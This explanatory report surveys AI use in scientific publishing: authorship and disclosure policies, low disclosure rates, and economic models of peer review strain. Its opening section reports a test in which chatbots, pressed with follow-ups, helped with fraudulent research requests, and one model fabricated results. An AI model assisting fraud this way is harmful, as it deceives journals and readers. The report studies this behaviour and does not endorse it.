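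Chatbots will often help with fraud if the user persists. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test of 13 models by Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher acting in a personal capacity, and Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv. The requests ranged from asking where an amateur could post a theory of gravity to asking for help submitting bad papers under a rival's name. GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when asked only once. After follow-ups such as "can you tell me more", every model helped with at least some of the requests. Grok-4 wrote a machine-learning paper with invented results.

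Anthropic's Claude models resisted the requests most, but Claude Code designed and ran most of the experiment, and a language model judged the answers. "Helping" also included giving information that a user might later misuse. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the ranking is out of date. The test also doesn't measure how many people make such requests.

### Language help and older problems

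Many scientists have a good reason to use AI for writing, because English is not their first language. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 72% of biomedical papers in 2025 from countries where most people are not native English speakers were AI-assisted, compared with 37% from English-speaking countries. In the *Science* study, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions had the largest gains in output, from 43% to 89% depending on the archive. Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may be better at noticing and removing words that AI overuses, so they may use AI more than they seem to.

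This is a strong argument against treating AI text as a sign of bad research. Polished English was always an unfair test of a scientist's work, so its decline as a signal is partly a gain. That gain could be lost if editors rely on famous names and institutions instead, as Kusumegi and colleagues fear. But a model can help with English without supplying the references, and an author who can't write fluently can still check that a cited paper exists.

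Weak and fraudulent papers were also common before ChatGPT. Companies known as paper mills were already selling fake manuscripts, and about a quarter of references in medical journals contained some error, according to reviews cited in the *Lancet* letter. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) accepts that unreliable papers are not new, but argues that AI has changed the resources needed to produce one. The figures on references support this argument. Completely invented references, which unlike a wrong page number leave readers with no source to find, were rare in biomedicine in 2023, but their rate rose more than twelvefold in about two years.

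### Cause, and the number of fully AI-generated papers

AI is probably responsible for most of that rise, which began in earnest in mid-2024, about when papers written with the first chatbots would have reached print in large numbers. Zhao and colleagues also found more hallucinated references in fields and individual papers with more signs of AI text. But careless or hurried authors may be more likely both to use AI and to skip checking, so this link doesn't show how much of the problem would disappear without AI. Topaz and colleagues mention paper mills and changes in journal indexing as other possible contributors.

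The cause of an invented reference is even harder to establish for a single paper. Sakai and colleagues found a nonexistent conference paper listed on Google Scholar, which other authors had then cited. An author who copies such an entry may never have used a language model. Sakai and colleagues therefore oppose automatic penalties for invented references, though citing one shows that the author did not read the source.

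Corpus studies cannot show how many published papers are fully AI-generated. The 89% estimate for biomedicine includes papers in which a language model reworded a single paragraph, and a detector may be unable to distinguish the output of an automated research system from human research that a model has written up. Telling them apart would require execution logs or an honest statement from the authors, but only 0.81% of astronomy papers from 2025 disclose any use of a language model.

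## Rules on authorship and disclosure, and how far authors follow them

Authors usually know how much AI contributed to their paper, and most leading journals now require them to disclose it. Almost all journals also refuse to list an AI system as an author. Many of these rules date from 2023, but far more journal authors use AI than disclose it.

### What the rules have in common

In the winter of 2022–2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, some researchers named it as a coauthor of their papers. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* describes the disagreement over this practice. Jenkins and Lin argued that an AI system could be an author if it contributed enough. Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, argued that researchers should not name AI systems as authors or use them at all in preparing manuscripts.

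Most leading journals let authors use AI if they disclose it. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) classified the policies of 5,114 leading journals. In January 2025, 3,556 of them allowed AI use with disclosure, 1,529 had no AI policy, 27 prohibited AI writing, and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more journals had adopted a disclosure rule. *Science* also came to allow AI help with writing, as long as authors declare it.

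The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, holds that AI systems cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) also bars AI authors in its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, and holds people "ultimately responsible" for the accuracy of anything AI helped to produce. The preprint server arXiv gives authors "full responsibility" for what they post and now bans them for a year over hallucinated references, according to Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026). *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act* (Blake, 2026) cites a tracker of 50 publishers and societies, which found that 46 ruled out AI authors and 45 required disclosure in autumn 2026.

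### Where they differ

There is much less agreement about what authors must disclose and in how much detail. The table gives the rules from ICMJE and PLOS's *Ethical Publishing Practice*. Blake describes the rules of the two large commercial publishers, and *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) describes those of the computing societies.

| Body | Disclosure rule |
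|---|---|
| ICMJE | Name the tool and what it was for |
| PLOS | In a section of the Methods, name the tool, explain how the authors used it and checked its output, and state which parts of the study or paper it affected |
| Elsevier | Include a separate declaration before the references |
| Springer Nature, publisher of *Nature* | Follow one of three tiers according to risk, with disclosure recommended even for low-risk help with language |
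| Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | Disclose any generated content, including code and citations, and disclose when in doubt |
| ACL | Disclose depending on how new the generated text or ideas are |
| AAAI and the engineering society IEEE | Disclose any use |

The table shows the rule that PLOS, a nonprofit publisher, had before it revised its policy in 2026. According to PLOS's *Research integrity*, the revision brought together the rules for authors, editors and reviewers. PLOS Medicine (2026) published an editorial about the changes on December 2.

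Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had a disclosure policy, and 29 of the 35 had based theirs closely on the policy of one of the four societies. None of the societies specifies what details a disclosure statement should contain. They wrote their first policies in early 2023 and have made only minor changes since. Chatbots could then draft a paragraph but not run a study, which may explain why the policies give little guidance on what to disclose about an automated research system.

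A few journals take more extreme positions. In January 2025, the *Annals of Mathematics* did not consider "papers generated using AI products". Taken literally, this rule would exclude an AI-written paper even if Lean had verified its proof. The *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions* did not ask authors to disclose AI use, because its editors could not screen for it consistently.

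Help with language causes the most confusion. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that many journals require disclosure when AI revises or edits a manuscript but not when it checks grammar and spelling, and that the difference is unclear. A model asked to correct a paragraph's grammar will often rewrite it. The publisher John Benjamins's *AI policy* also permits some uses without disclosure. Bradford, in *The Scientist*, quotes a critic who wants publishers to drop exemptions for "light editing" because nobody can say where it ends. Aldawsari (2026), in *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, would instead match the disclosure to the risk, since a yes-or-no statement doesn't distinguish between using AI to correct spelling and using it to interpret data.

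*Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use*, an orthopedics review, calls the ban on AI authors "largely symbolic". Journals state this rule more consistently than any other, but they give less attention to fabricated references and data errors introduced by AI, which do more damage.

### The argument against AI authors

The argument behind the ban has two premises and a conclusion:

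1. An author must be able to answer for the work.
2. An AI system cannot be held responsible for anything.
3. Therefore an AI system cannot be an author.

Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) defend both premises in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*. For the first, they point out that if other scientists cannot reproduce a published result or suspect that someone fabricated an image, somebody has to answer questions, hand over data, correct the paper and, if necessary, face an investigation. Authors also have to consent to publication, and Resnik and colleagues argue that only a being able to make informed choices based on its own values can do that.

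For the second premise, Resnik and colleagues distinguish causing something from being morally responsible for it. A three-year-old who knocks a plate off a shop's shelf has caused the damage, but the parent who should have been watching is responsible. To be morally responsible, an actor must understand its duties and have its own motivation to fulfill them. They find too little evidence that current AI systems have the traits this requires, such as consciousness, self-awareness, or emotions like guilt. They acknowledge that the question is controversial and that some philosophers credit current systems with a degree of moral agency.

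The second premise has a practical defense that does not depend on consciousness. As Mo argues, an agent has no reputation to lose. Its developer may have withdrawn the model by the time someone questions the paper, and a journal cannot discipline the agent in a way that makes its next paper more careful. Someone who believes that AI systems understand morality could still conclude that they cannot do what journals need from an author.

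The first premise is easier to attack. In *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) accepts that AI systems cannot answer for papers but denies that science requires authors to do so. When a surgeon and a statistician write a paper together, for example, neither may be able to defend the other's part. Levy offers journals three options. They could drop responsibility as a criterion for authorship. They could keep it and exclude AI, but would then have to change how they treat human authors too. Or they could require each author to take responsibility only for a particular intellectual contribution.

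Resnik and colleagues reply that someone must be accountable when, for instance, unreliable data lead to the approval of a medical product. This is a good reason to require at least one accountable person on every paper, but it does not show that every author must be accountable for the whole paper. A consistent rule could therefore allow an AI system as a coauthor if an accountable person is also an author. But a system gains nothing from the credit, and listing it could make it unclear who is responsible for its part of the work.

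If a fully automated system did nearly everything in a study and a person only read the draft, there may be no one who qualifies as an author. Resnik and colleagues recommend that people take a substantial part from the beginning. If they haven't, they may still be able to make a valuable contribution by auditing the data or repeating an experiment, which would also make the paper more trustworthy. If nobody does this, a journal can only reject the paper or publish it under the name of someone who did not do the work.

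Some critics think the ban on AI authorship will not last, because AI systems may gain moral agency or legal personhood. Resnik and colleagues answer that eight-year-olds aren't allowed to vote, even though they will be adults in ten years. They also note that US law has given corporations rights for more than 130 years without recognizing them as inventors.

### Disclosure without credit

The organizers of Agents4Science object that banning AI authors gives researchers a reason to hide AI's part in their work. The objection is strong, because a researcher who admits that an AI system designed, ran and wrote up a study also admits to having a weak claim to be its author.

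Resnik and colleagues reply that researchers can disclose what a system did without giving it credit. They would treat it like an electron microscope, naming it in the methods section with its version number and exactly what it contributed. They also suggest giving each system a tracking number, like the ORCID numbers that identify researchers. Anyone could then look up the papers a system had worked on and see whether a particular error recurred. But developers update their systems constantly, so someone would have to decide when an update requires a new number.

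Their proposal shows that readers can learn what AI did even if it isn't listed as an author. But researchers who contributed little could still lose authorship by disclosing AI's role, so they still have a reason to hide it. Agents4Science removed that reason by requiring an AI first author and asking how much of the work AI did at each stage, but nobody has measured whether its authors were more honest than others.

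### How many authors disclose

The best-known figure on compliance comes from a study by He and Bu, later published in *PNAS*. They searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for keywords that might indicate a disclosure, then had a language model judge whether each matching passage disclosed AI help with writing. They found that 76 papers, or 0.1%, disclosed such help.

That figure is accurate for their sample but doesn't reflect current practice well. About 94% of the papers came from 2023 and 2024, and the share disclosing AI use rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025. The search also left out other kinds of AI help, such as writing the code for an experiment. About two thirds of the full texts, including some from before 2023, were from journals that publish most of their articles open access, because those were easiest to download.

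He and Bu estimate that in early 2025, about 40 papers showed signs of AI writing for every one that disclosed AI use. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reported this as one suspected paper in 40 admitting to AI use. Not all the papers without a disclosure broke a rule, since some journals had no policy and others exempted minor editing.

The policies seem to have made little difference. AI writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. Two thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use were in journals with a policy, which is close to the share of all journals that had one. But He and Bu didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, and some of the papers were probably published before the policy existed.

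In *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, Cokyasar (2026) found a higher disclosure rate in a random sample of 12,866 engineering articles that included subscription journals. He read every stored document that his software flagged and counted only statements that the authors had used AI on the text. Such statements appeared in 1.1% of articles from 2024 and 3.7% of articles from 2025. Elsevier published 79 of the 98 articles from 2025 that disclosed AI use.

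| Papers | Period | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Many fields, mostly open access | 2023 to early 2025 | 0.1% |
| Engineering, all publishers | 2025 | 3.7% |
| Engineering, Elsevier only | 2025 | 7.0% |
| Engineering, without Elsevier | 2025 | 1.3% |
| One ophthalmology journal | January 2024 to May 2026 | 4.4% |
| Papers accepted at EMNLP | 2025 | 40% |
| Papers submitted to ICLR | 2026 conference | 64% |

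The ophthalmology figure comes from *Lexical Diffusion*, and the two conference figures come from Mohapatra and Pruthi. The rates are highest where a publisher or conference specifically asks authors about AI use. Elsevier asks for a separate declaration, ICLR encouraged a separate section on AI use, and EMNLP let authors disclose in a submission checklist. Computer scientists may also be more comfortable with AI than other researchers, so these requests probably don't explain the whole difference.

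Even 7% is far below the likely level of use. Cokyasar cites a Wiley survey from August 2025 in which 84% of 2,430 researchers said they used AI tools in their work, though not necessarily for writing. In orthopedics, Sweeney and colleagues reported a 90% prevalence of AI use but only 1% disclosure. According to the review of orthopedic policies, dishonesty should not be blamed for the whole gap, because detectors may flag too many papers and the journals' rules are inconsistent.

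Disclosure rates are higher at the conferences, but the statements don't necessarily tell readers much. Mohapatra and Pruthi analyzed 12,577 statements from ICLR submissions and found that 96.5% mentioned editing text, 16.1% mentioned writing or editing code, and 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data. Few authors may have used AI for code or synthetic data, or they may have disclosed only the uses they expected readers to accept.

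Ninety-five ICLR submissions contained the same statement, word for word, that a language model polished the writing and had no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design. Shared authorship did not explain the repetition, and the detector Pangram classified the statement as AI-generated. The statement may be true of some of those papers, but readers have little reason to rely on it.

### What researchers admit and expect

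Many researchers don't regard disclosure as essential. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites a 2025 *Nature* survey of 5,000 researchers, in which 17% of mid-career researchers had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it. Another 47% had not done this but would be willing to. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a separate survey of 777 researchers, in which possible reasons for not disclosing included having personally judged the use appropriate and seeing AI as a normal tool.

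Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists how necessary it was to disclose AI use in 21 research tasks, from 1 (not needed) to 5 (always necessary). The average rating was 2.95. The tasks rated highest, such as generating synthetic data (4.02) and proposing new hypotheses (3.54), are the ones for which authors disclose AI use least. Writing or editing code scored 2.96, and improving a paper's readability scored below 2.5. Ratings rose by about half a point when AI did most of the work under loose supervision, and fell by almost as much when people did most of it and checked the output closely.

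The surveyed readers also wanted different information from what many rules require. About 71% expected authors to take responsibility for the work, and 62% expected them to explain how people had overseen the AI. Fewer than half wanted the name of the model, although naming the tool is one of ICMJE's two requirements. PLOS's rule comes closer to what they wanted because it requires authors to explain how they checked the output. Authors took responsibility for AI-assisted work in only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP ones. The survey sample was small, and people with strong opinions on disclosure were probably more likely to answer.

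### Whether disclosure counts against authors

He and Bu suggest that authors don't disclose their use of AI partly because they fear that editors and reviewers will think less of their work. Matsubara adds that authors who admit to using AI may fear a lower score for a polished manuscript, while those who didn't use it may fear being asked why not if their English is poor.

An experiment by Akpinar and colleagues, summarized by Mohapatra and Pruthi, suggests that the effect of disclosure depends on what authors disclose. Readers rated research abstracts accompanied by statements of how much of the writing was done by people and how much by AI. Abstracts written by people and edited by AI were rated highest for clarity, while those written entirely by AI were rated lowest for quality and trust. Without a statement, readers speculated about where the text came from, and adding one made the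 text seem more trustworthy.

Authors may therefore lose no trust by disclosing AI editing, but readers trusted the honest label for an AI-generated paper least. The experiment used abstracts, so reviewers with a full paper and its data might react differently. He and Bu also cite research by Schilke and Reimann, from outside scientific publishing, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust.

*When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) argues that simply stating that AI was used can lead readers to judge the researcher before they can see how the output was checked. If so, requiring authors to disclose only whether they used AI penalizes careful authors who answer truthfully. Requiring them to also explain how they checked the results would let them show their care.

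Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that disclosure could also bias reviewers, because an author who reports using AI for translation may reveal that English is not their first language. They suggest hiding disclosures about language help until the review is over.

### Editors who did not act

An author who ignores a disclosure rule may face no consequences even if a reviewer notices. Kevin Munger, a social scientist and journal editor, describes three such cases in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad* (2026). Over two months, reputable journals asked him to review three manuscripts that he judged to be largely or substantially AI-generated. All three journals required disclosure, but the authors disclosed nothing or understated their use of AI.

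Munger wrote to the editors each time, and they always declined to act. They told him he could raise his concerns in a critical review. Some said they could not do more because the company that owned the journal did not allow them to formally enforce the policy.

These cases come from one reviewer, who recognized the AI writing by its style, which is not proof. The editors' explanation is more informative than his count of cases. If a publisher forbids its editors to enforce a disclosure rule, they could not act even on strong evidence of a violation. Any risk that comes with disclosing then falls only on authors who follow the rule.

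Munger thinks journals could plausibly run every submission through the AI detector Pangram, leaving editors to decide how much AI text to tolerate. His colleague Drew Dimmery worries that once a detector becomes part of the bureaucracy, it will stay there even as it becomes less useful. They agree that a simpler remedy is for editors to reject badly written papers without sending them to reviewers. The editor would not have to prove or even mention AI use, and Munger guesses that a full review takes about 20 times as long as such a rejection. The special issue Munger is helping to edit assumes that authors will use AI at every stage, but requires them to verify the output and make sure it is good.

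This would save reviewers time and avoid false accusations. But it favors good prose, which models can increasingly produce. It would pass a well-written paper that reports the best of 20 runs, and might reject a sound paper by a researcher who struggles with English.

### A record of decisions

Some researchers already disclose more than the rules require. The computer scientist William Kretschmer wants journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed disclosure, and he sets an example in his essay *On AI Disclosures* (2026). He wrote all the text himself, but used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples of computer use in mathematics, search for legal precedents, find words he could define but not recall, and help with the bibliography.

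A disclosure that lists tasks shows where a researcher used AI but not how it changed the research. *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (Trattner, 2026, *PLOS Biology*) proposes that researchers also keep a short record, during the work, of the choices that AI shaped. Trattner is concerned that AI now helps researchers decide what to study, and that others cannot check those decisions from an ordinary disclosure. *Disclosure is not documentation* draws a similar distinction between declaring AI use and documenting it.

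To illustrate what one entry might contain, suppose a laboratory can afford to test three genes for a role in a disease and asks a language model to rank 40 candidates.

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Date and stage | March 3, before any experiments |
| Decision | Which three of the 40 genes to test |
| What the AI did | Ranked all 40 from published abstracts; the model version, prompt and full ranking are on file |
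| What the researchers did | Took the first, second and fourth genes, and skipped the third because they had no suitable mice |
| How they checked | Read the papers the model cited for the top four genes, and found that one did not support the claimed link |
| What they left out | The other 37 genes, which remain untested |

An ordinary disclosure would say only that the researchers used a certain model to help select genes. With this entry, another laboratory could run the same prompt on a different model, compare the rankings, and look for a bias toward heavily studied genes. If the original ranking had that bias, an important gene might be among the 37 that the original laboratory never tested.

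Later entries could cover how the reported results were chosen. If a system produced 20 variants of a method and the paper reports one, the entry would state how many it ran, who or what chose the winner, and whether the test scores were already known. Readers could then judge whether post-hoc selection inflated the result. An execution log may record that all 20 variants ran but not why the paper omits 19 of them.

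A record of research decisions and the reasons for them is harder to keep for an automated system, which makes far more choices than anyone could write up. Someone would have to define which choices to record, perhaps the research question, the data, the main measure and any change of plan. The system could write the entries itself, but its stated reasons may not reflect how it reached a decision, so an auditor would need to compare them with the system's log. An outsider should also be able to verify when each entry was made, because both people and models can supply a reason that fits the results once they are in.

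## Theoretical models of cheap writing and costly checking

A disclosure or a decision record helps only if someone has time to read it. Several economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of what happens when AI makes papers much less work to write but no less work to check. These models show what follows from their assumptions. They can't prove that anything is happening, and their value depends on how realistic the assumptions are.

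The models share the idea that a polished paper used to signal the work behind it. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, calls the written paper a "proof of work" that AI has broken. Once a language model can write a coherent paper in an afternoon, readers can no longer judge from the paper's existence and polish how much work went into it, so they have to check the work itself. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) gives the simplest arithmetic. If researchers produce *k* times as many plausible manuscripts and reviewers' time stays the same, each manuscript gets about 1/*k* as much checking.

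*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) provides some evidence from another market, the freelancing site Freelancer.com, where a carefully written application used to be a sign of a good worker. Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to the site's data, then simulated the market with applications that carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

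### Which papers readers check

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models a field of authors and readers. Each author has a reputation *ρ*, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that a paper by that author is correct. Writing *n* papers costs the author *c*_w*n*²/2, where *c*_w measures how expensive writing is. Each paper brings the author a benefit *b*₀, such as a longer publication list, and a further benefit *b* if readers use it. If readers use the author's papers with probability *u*, the author does best to write

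*n* = (*b*₀ + *bu*) ÷ *c*_w

papers. Halving the cost of writing therefore doubles the number of papers, including those that nobody reads.

For readers, using a correct result is worth *V* and using a wrong one does damage *D*. They choose the best of three options for each paper:

- Ignore it, for a payoff of 0.
- Trust it without checking, for an average payoff of *ρV* − (1 − *ρ*)*D*.
- Check it and use it only if it is correct, for an average payoff of *ρV* − *c*_v, where *c*_v is the cost of checking.

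One check takes *κ* units of attention, and the whole field has *A* units. The cost of checking is *c*_v = *λκ*, where *λ* is the value of a unit of attention in its best other use. This value is zero when the field has attention to spare and rises as more papers need checking.

Readers who compare the payoffs ignore authors whose reputation is below *c*_v/*V*, trust those at or above 1 − *c*_v/*D*, and check those in between. It isn't worth spending a day checking a paper that is almost certainly wrong or almost certainly right. As writing gets easier, checking takes more effort, and the range of reputations that readers check shrinks from both ends until it closes at *D*/(*V* + *D*).

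The table applies Kuhle's equations to his illustrative values, with *V*, *b*₀ and *b* equal to 1, *D* equal to 2, and reputations spread evenly from 0 to 1. In the first row, readers have just enough attention to check everything.

| Cost of writing | Readers ignore authors below | Readers trust authors above | Share of papers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| One half | 0.35 | 0.82 | 52% |
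| One tenth | 0.61 | 0.70 | 11% |
| One hundredth | 0.66 | 0.67 | 1% |

In the model, when writing takes a tenth of the resources it took at the start, an author who is right 60% of the time has no readers. Readers of an author who is right 75% of the time never check the papers, so they also use the quarter that are wrong. Kuhle points out that the same rule could describe a journal that rejects unknown authors without review, sends the middle group to referees and accepts famous authors without review.

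The outcome depends on attention and costs only through the ratio *A* × *c*_w ÷ *κ*. AI can therefore also improve the outcome, because the middle band widens if the attention needed for a check falls by a larger proportion than the cost of writing. For example, if the cost of writing in the second row of the table halved again while the attention per check fell to a quarter, readers could check every paper.

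### When the literature repeats the AI's mistakes

Readers who are short of time may ask an AI to summarize the literature instead of reading it. Kuhle considers a yes-or-no question that many papers address. A share *s* of them give the same AI's answer, which is right with probability *p*. Each of the other papers results from careful, independent work and is right with probability *q*, which is more than one half. The summary reports the majority answer.

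If the AI is right, most papers are right too. If the AI is wrong, the careful papers that reach the correct answer make up (1 − *s*)*q* of the total, which is a majority only if *s* is below 1 − 1/(2*q*). With *q* = 0.8, correct papers are still the majority as long as fewer than 37.5% of papers repeat the AI's error.

As writing takes less effort, the share of AI-written papers moves toward that limit. A careful author also spends effort *c*_I on independent work, which AI does not reduce. Suppose one author in ten copies the AI, and independent work takes as much effort as writing. Copied papers then make up 18% of the literature. If the effort of writing falls by 90%, they make up 55%, even though no more authors are copying.

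AI review lowers the limit. Kuhle's AI reviewer accepts every paper that agrees with its own answer, but accepts a dissenting paper only with probability *r*. The summary is then reliable only if *s* is below

1 − 1/(*q*(1 + *r*)).

| Chance of accepting a dissenting paper (*r*) | Limit on the share of AI-written papers, for *q* = 0.8 | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | The reviewer accepts all dissent, so review makes no difference |
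| 0.5 | About 0.17 | Half of the dissent disappears, and about one AI-written paper in six is enough to tip the majority |
| 0.25 | 0 | When the AI is wrong, the summary is too, even if no author used AI |

Suppose there are 100 papers on a question that the AI gets wrong, and the AI wrote 20 of them. Of the 80 careful papers, 64 are right and 16 are wrong, so right papers outnumber wrong ones 64 to 36. If the AI reviewer rejects half of the papers that disagree with it, 32 right papers remain and the 36 wrong ones become the majority.

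The formula gives the conditions for this kind of failure, but the damage also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Summaries from an AI that is right 95% of the time would still be more reliable than one careful paper that is right 80% of the time. The greater danger is that all readers make the same mistake, and that review has removed the papers that could correct it. Kuhle suggests having summaries draw on unreviewed preprints. This restores the 37.5% limit, but it can't help once AI-written papers exceed that limit, and mass-produced papers are easiest to post on preprint servers.

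### How authors and reviewers adapt

In Kuhle's model, authors choose how much to write but not how carefully to work. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models authors who divide their effort between being right and looking good to reviewers who don't check. As checks become rarer, authors gain more from effort spent on appearance, and beyond a certain point their best choice is to put no effort into being right. A venue's scores can still appear reliable while this happens. If submissions need four times the available checking capacity, and the errors in unchecked judgments vary as much as the papers' true quality, the model's formula still gives a correlation of 0.8 between scores and quality.

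In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) model reviewers who adapt as well as authors. Authors choose between acceptance-oriented research, which they design to do well in review, and exploratory research, whose reception is less certain. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and proxy assessment, which relies on signs of quality that are easy to check, such as presentation or an automated score. Both authors and reviewers can use AI for either of their options.

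An author's payoff is the benefit of acceptance times the chance of getting it, minus the cost of the research. In the main example, acceptance is worth 1, an acceptance-oriented paper costs 0.1, and an exploratory paper costs 0.2.

| Type of research | Careful review: chance of acceptance | Careful review: payoff | Proxy review: chance of acceptance | Proxy review: payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
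| Acceptance-oriented | 65% − 20 points = 45% | 0.35 | 65% | 0.55 |
| Exploratory | 65% | 0.45 | 45% | 0.25 |

Reviewers weigh the time that proxy assessment saves against the value they place on being accurate. The saving grows with their workload, which Liu and colleagues assume rises as more authors turn to acceptance-oriented work. Let *x* be the share of authors doing such work and *y* the share of reviews that use proxy assessment. People gradually move to whatever pays better:

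rate of change of *x* = *x*(1 − *x*)(−0.1 + 0.4*y*)

rate of change of *y* = *y*(1 − *y*)(−0.2 + 0.4*x*)

Acceptance-oriented work therefore spreads once more than a quarter of reviews are proxy assessments, and proxy assessment spreads once more than half of authors do acceptance-oriented work. A field that starts below both thresholds ends up with exploratory research and careful review, while one that starts above both ends up with acceptance-oriented work and proxy assessment. If a field starts above only one threshold, the result depends on the starting point and on which group adapts faster. Once a field has settled into proxy review, nobody gains by changing first, because an author who switches to exploratory work earns 0.25 instead of 0.55 and a reviewer who starts checking carefully loses time.

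Reviewers accept 65% of papers in both outcomes, so publication counts look the same. But if an accepted exploratory paper is worth 1 to science and an acceptance-oriented one 0.6, the value per submission falls by 40%, from 0.65 to 0.39. The model explains how a field could get stuck in the proxy outcome, but whether that outcome is worse depends on the 0.6, which is an assumption. If the figure were 1.2, the proxy outcome would be better, at 0.78 per submission.

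In a variant more relevant to automated research systems, acceptance-oriented authors write two papers in the time others write one. They earn 0.70 to the others' 0.45 even when every review is careful, so careful review alone no longer protects exploratory research. The total value of accepted work would be higher than in the careful outcome, 0.78 compared with 0.65, but readers would have twice as many papers to get through.

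In the main example, a field can escape proxy review if an outside body guarantees careful assessment for more than 75% of submissions, which would be difficult in a field short of reviewers. A large enough reward for careful reviewing also works, and it can end once enough people have switched. Stricter acceptance standards alone may not help. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026), another model of authors, reviewers and editors, finds that once AI-assisted reviewing is common, editors do best to monitor reviews and select papers less strictly.

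### Moving the cost of checking to authors

Kuhle's ratio suggests three remedies: find more reviewers, make papers more expensive to submit, or make them easier to check. Ma favors the third, by having authors do more of the work. Authors usually know which evidence supports which claim and what they have assumed, but they turn this structure into prose, so each reader who wants to check the argument has to reconstruct it. Authors could save readers this effort by recording the structure once.

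Ma's proposed record is a "blueprint", a diagram that accompanies the paper. It presents claims, evidence and assumptions as separate items, with links showing which ones support or contradict each other. A reviewer can examine one claim and attach an objection to it without working through the whole paper. The idea comes from a tool mathematicians use to divide a long proof into small pieces for checking in Lean.

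Whether blueprints save time overall depends on how many people check each paper. If a blueprint takes an author ten hours and saves each checker two, it breaks even at five checkers. According to Liu and colleagues' figures, ICLR's 2026 submissions had about four reviews each. Ma expects AI to do much of the structuring, which would lower the number of checkers needed to break even. But an automated system could then also produce a neat blueprint for a bad paper, so requiring blueprints would do little to discourage mass production. Ma accepts that people will game blueprints, but argues that a false one at least commits the author to specific links that a reviewer can test.

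Ma also considers the objection that better AI checkers would solve the problem without any new format, and gives two replies. The first, which is convincing, is that paper mills can keep using poor tools as long as plausible papers bring rewards. The second is that a better generator lets one person produce many papers, while each check covers only one. This reply is weaker because AI checkers can also work on thousands of papers at once, as AAAI's reviewing system did.

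Kostakos would split the paper into a 1,500-word brief, which people would read to judge whether the work is worthwhile, and an appendix of records, with no length limit, which AI models would verify. Both proposals still need testing, and neither deals with a result that an author selected from many unrecorded runs.

Submission fees would restore some of the deterrent that AI removed by making papers easier to write. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, found that 113 of 500 economics journals charge a fee, including 68% of the top 50. In his model, authors usually send a rejected paper to another journal, so a fee reduces the total work of refereeing only if they give up sooner or go to journals that ask for fewer reports. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, compares fees with a limit on submissions per author. A limit makes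 authors choose their best papers, but it is too strict for someone who has several good ones. A fee is more flexible but may exclude some authors entirely.

### Testing the assumptions

The assumption that checking remains laborious is already false for formal proofs. AI reviews also take little effort, but they don't establish whether a paper is correct, as a check in Kuhle's model does. For most experimental work, easy checks cover only part of what a reader needs to know. They still help, and You et al. argue that developers should build AI tools that test the evidence instead of predicting the scores people would give.

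Kuhle also takes the amount of attention as fixed. In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) lets reviewers decide how much time to give, based on how much they expect to contribute. In his model, editors use the scope of a paper to tell strong researchers from weak ones. As papers become easier to produce, scope becomes easier to imitate, so more review time goes to weak work, reviewers find the job less worthwhile, and some withdraw. Beyond some point, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may fall. This harm would not occur if editors could observe quality directly, so a reliable way to screen papers before review would be especially valuable.

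Industry figures cited by Achim show that reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. The number of invitations more than doubled over roughly the same period, so the total number of reviews would have stayed about the same. This fits Kuhle's fixed supply of attention better than a mass withdrawal of reviewers.

Reputation can substitute for reading, but only while it is accurate. In Kuhle's model, authors' reputations exactly match their reliability. Real reputations rest on past work, much of it from before AI, so an established scientist who starts putting their name to unchecked AI output could keep a good reputation for years. If nobody checks famous authors' work, that reputation won't be corrected. The finance experiment with the Nobel laureate showed that reviewers rely on authors' names, and *Justice in Judgment* (2025) found that AI reviewers do too. But these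 findings don't show that reviewers rely more on reputation as writing gets easier, as Kuhle predicts.

The assumption that AI-written papers all make the same mistake is too strong, but language models do often share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which Kuhle cites, found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some agreement among wrong answers is inevitable when there are only a few wrong options.

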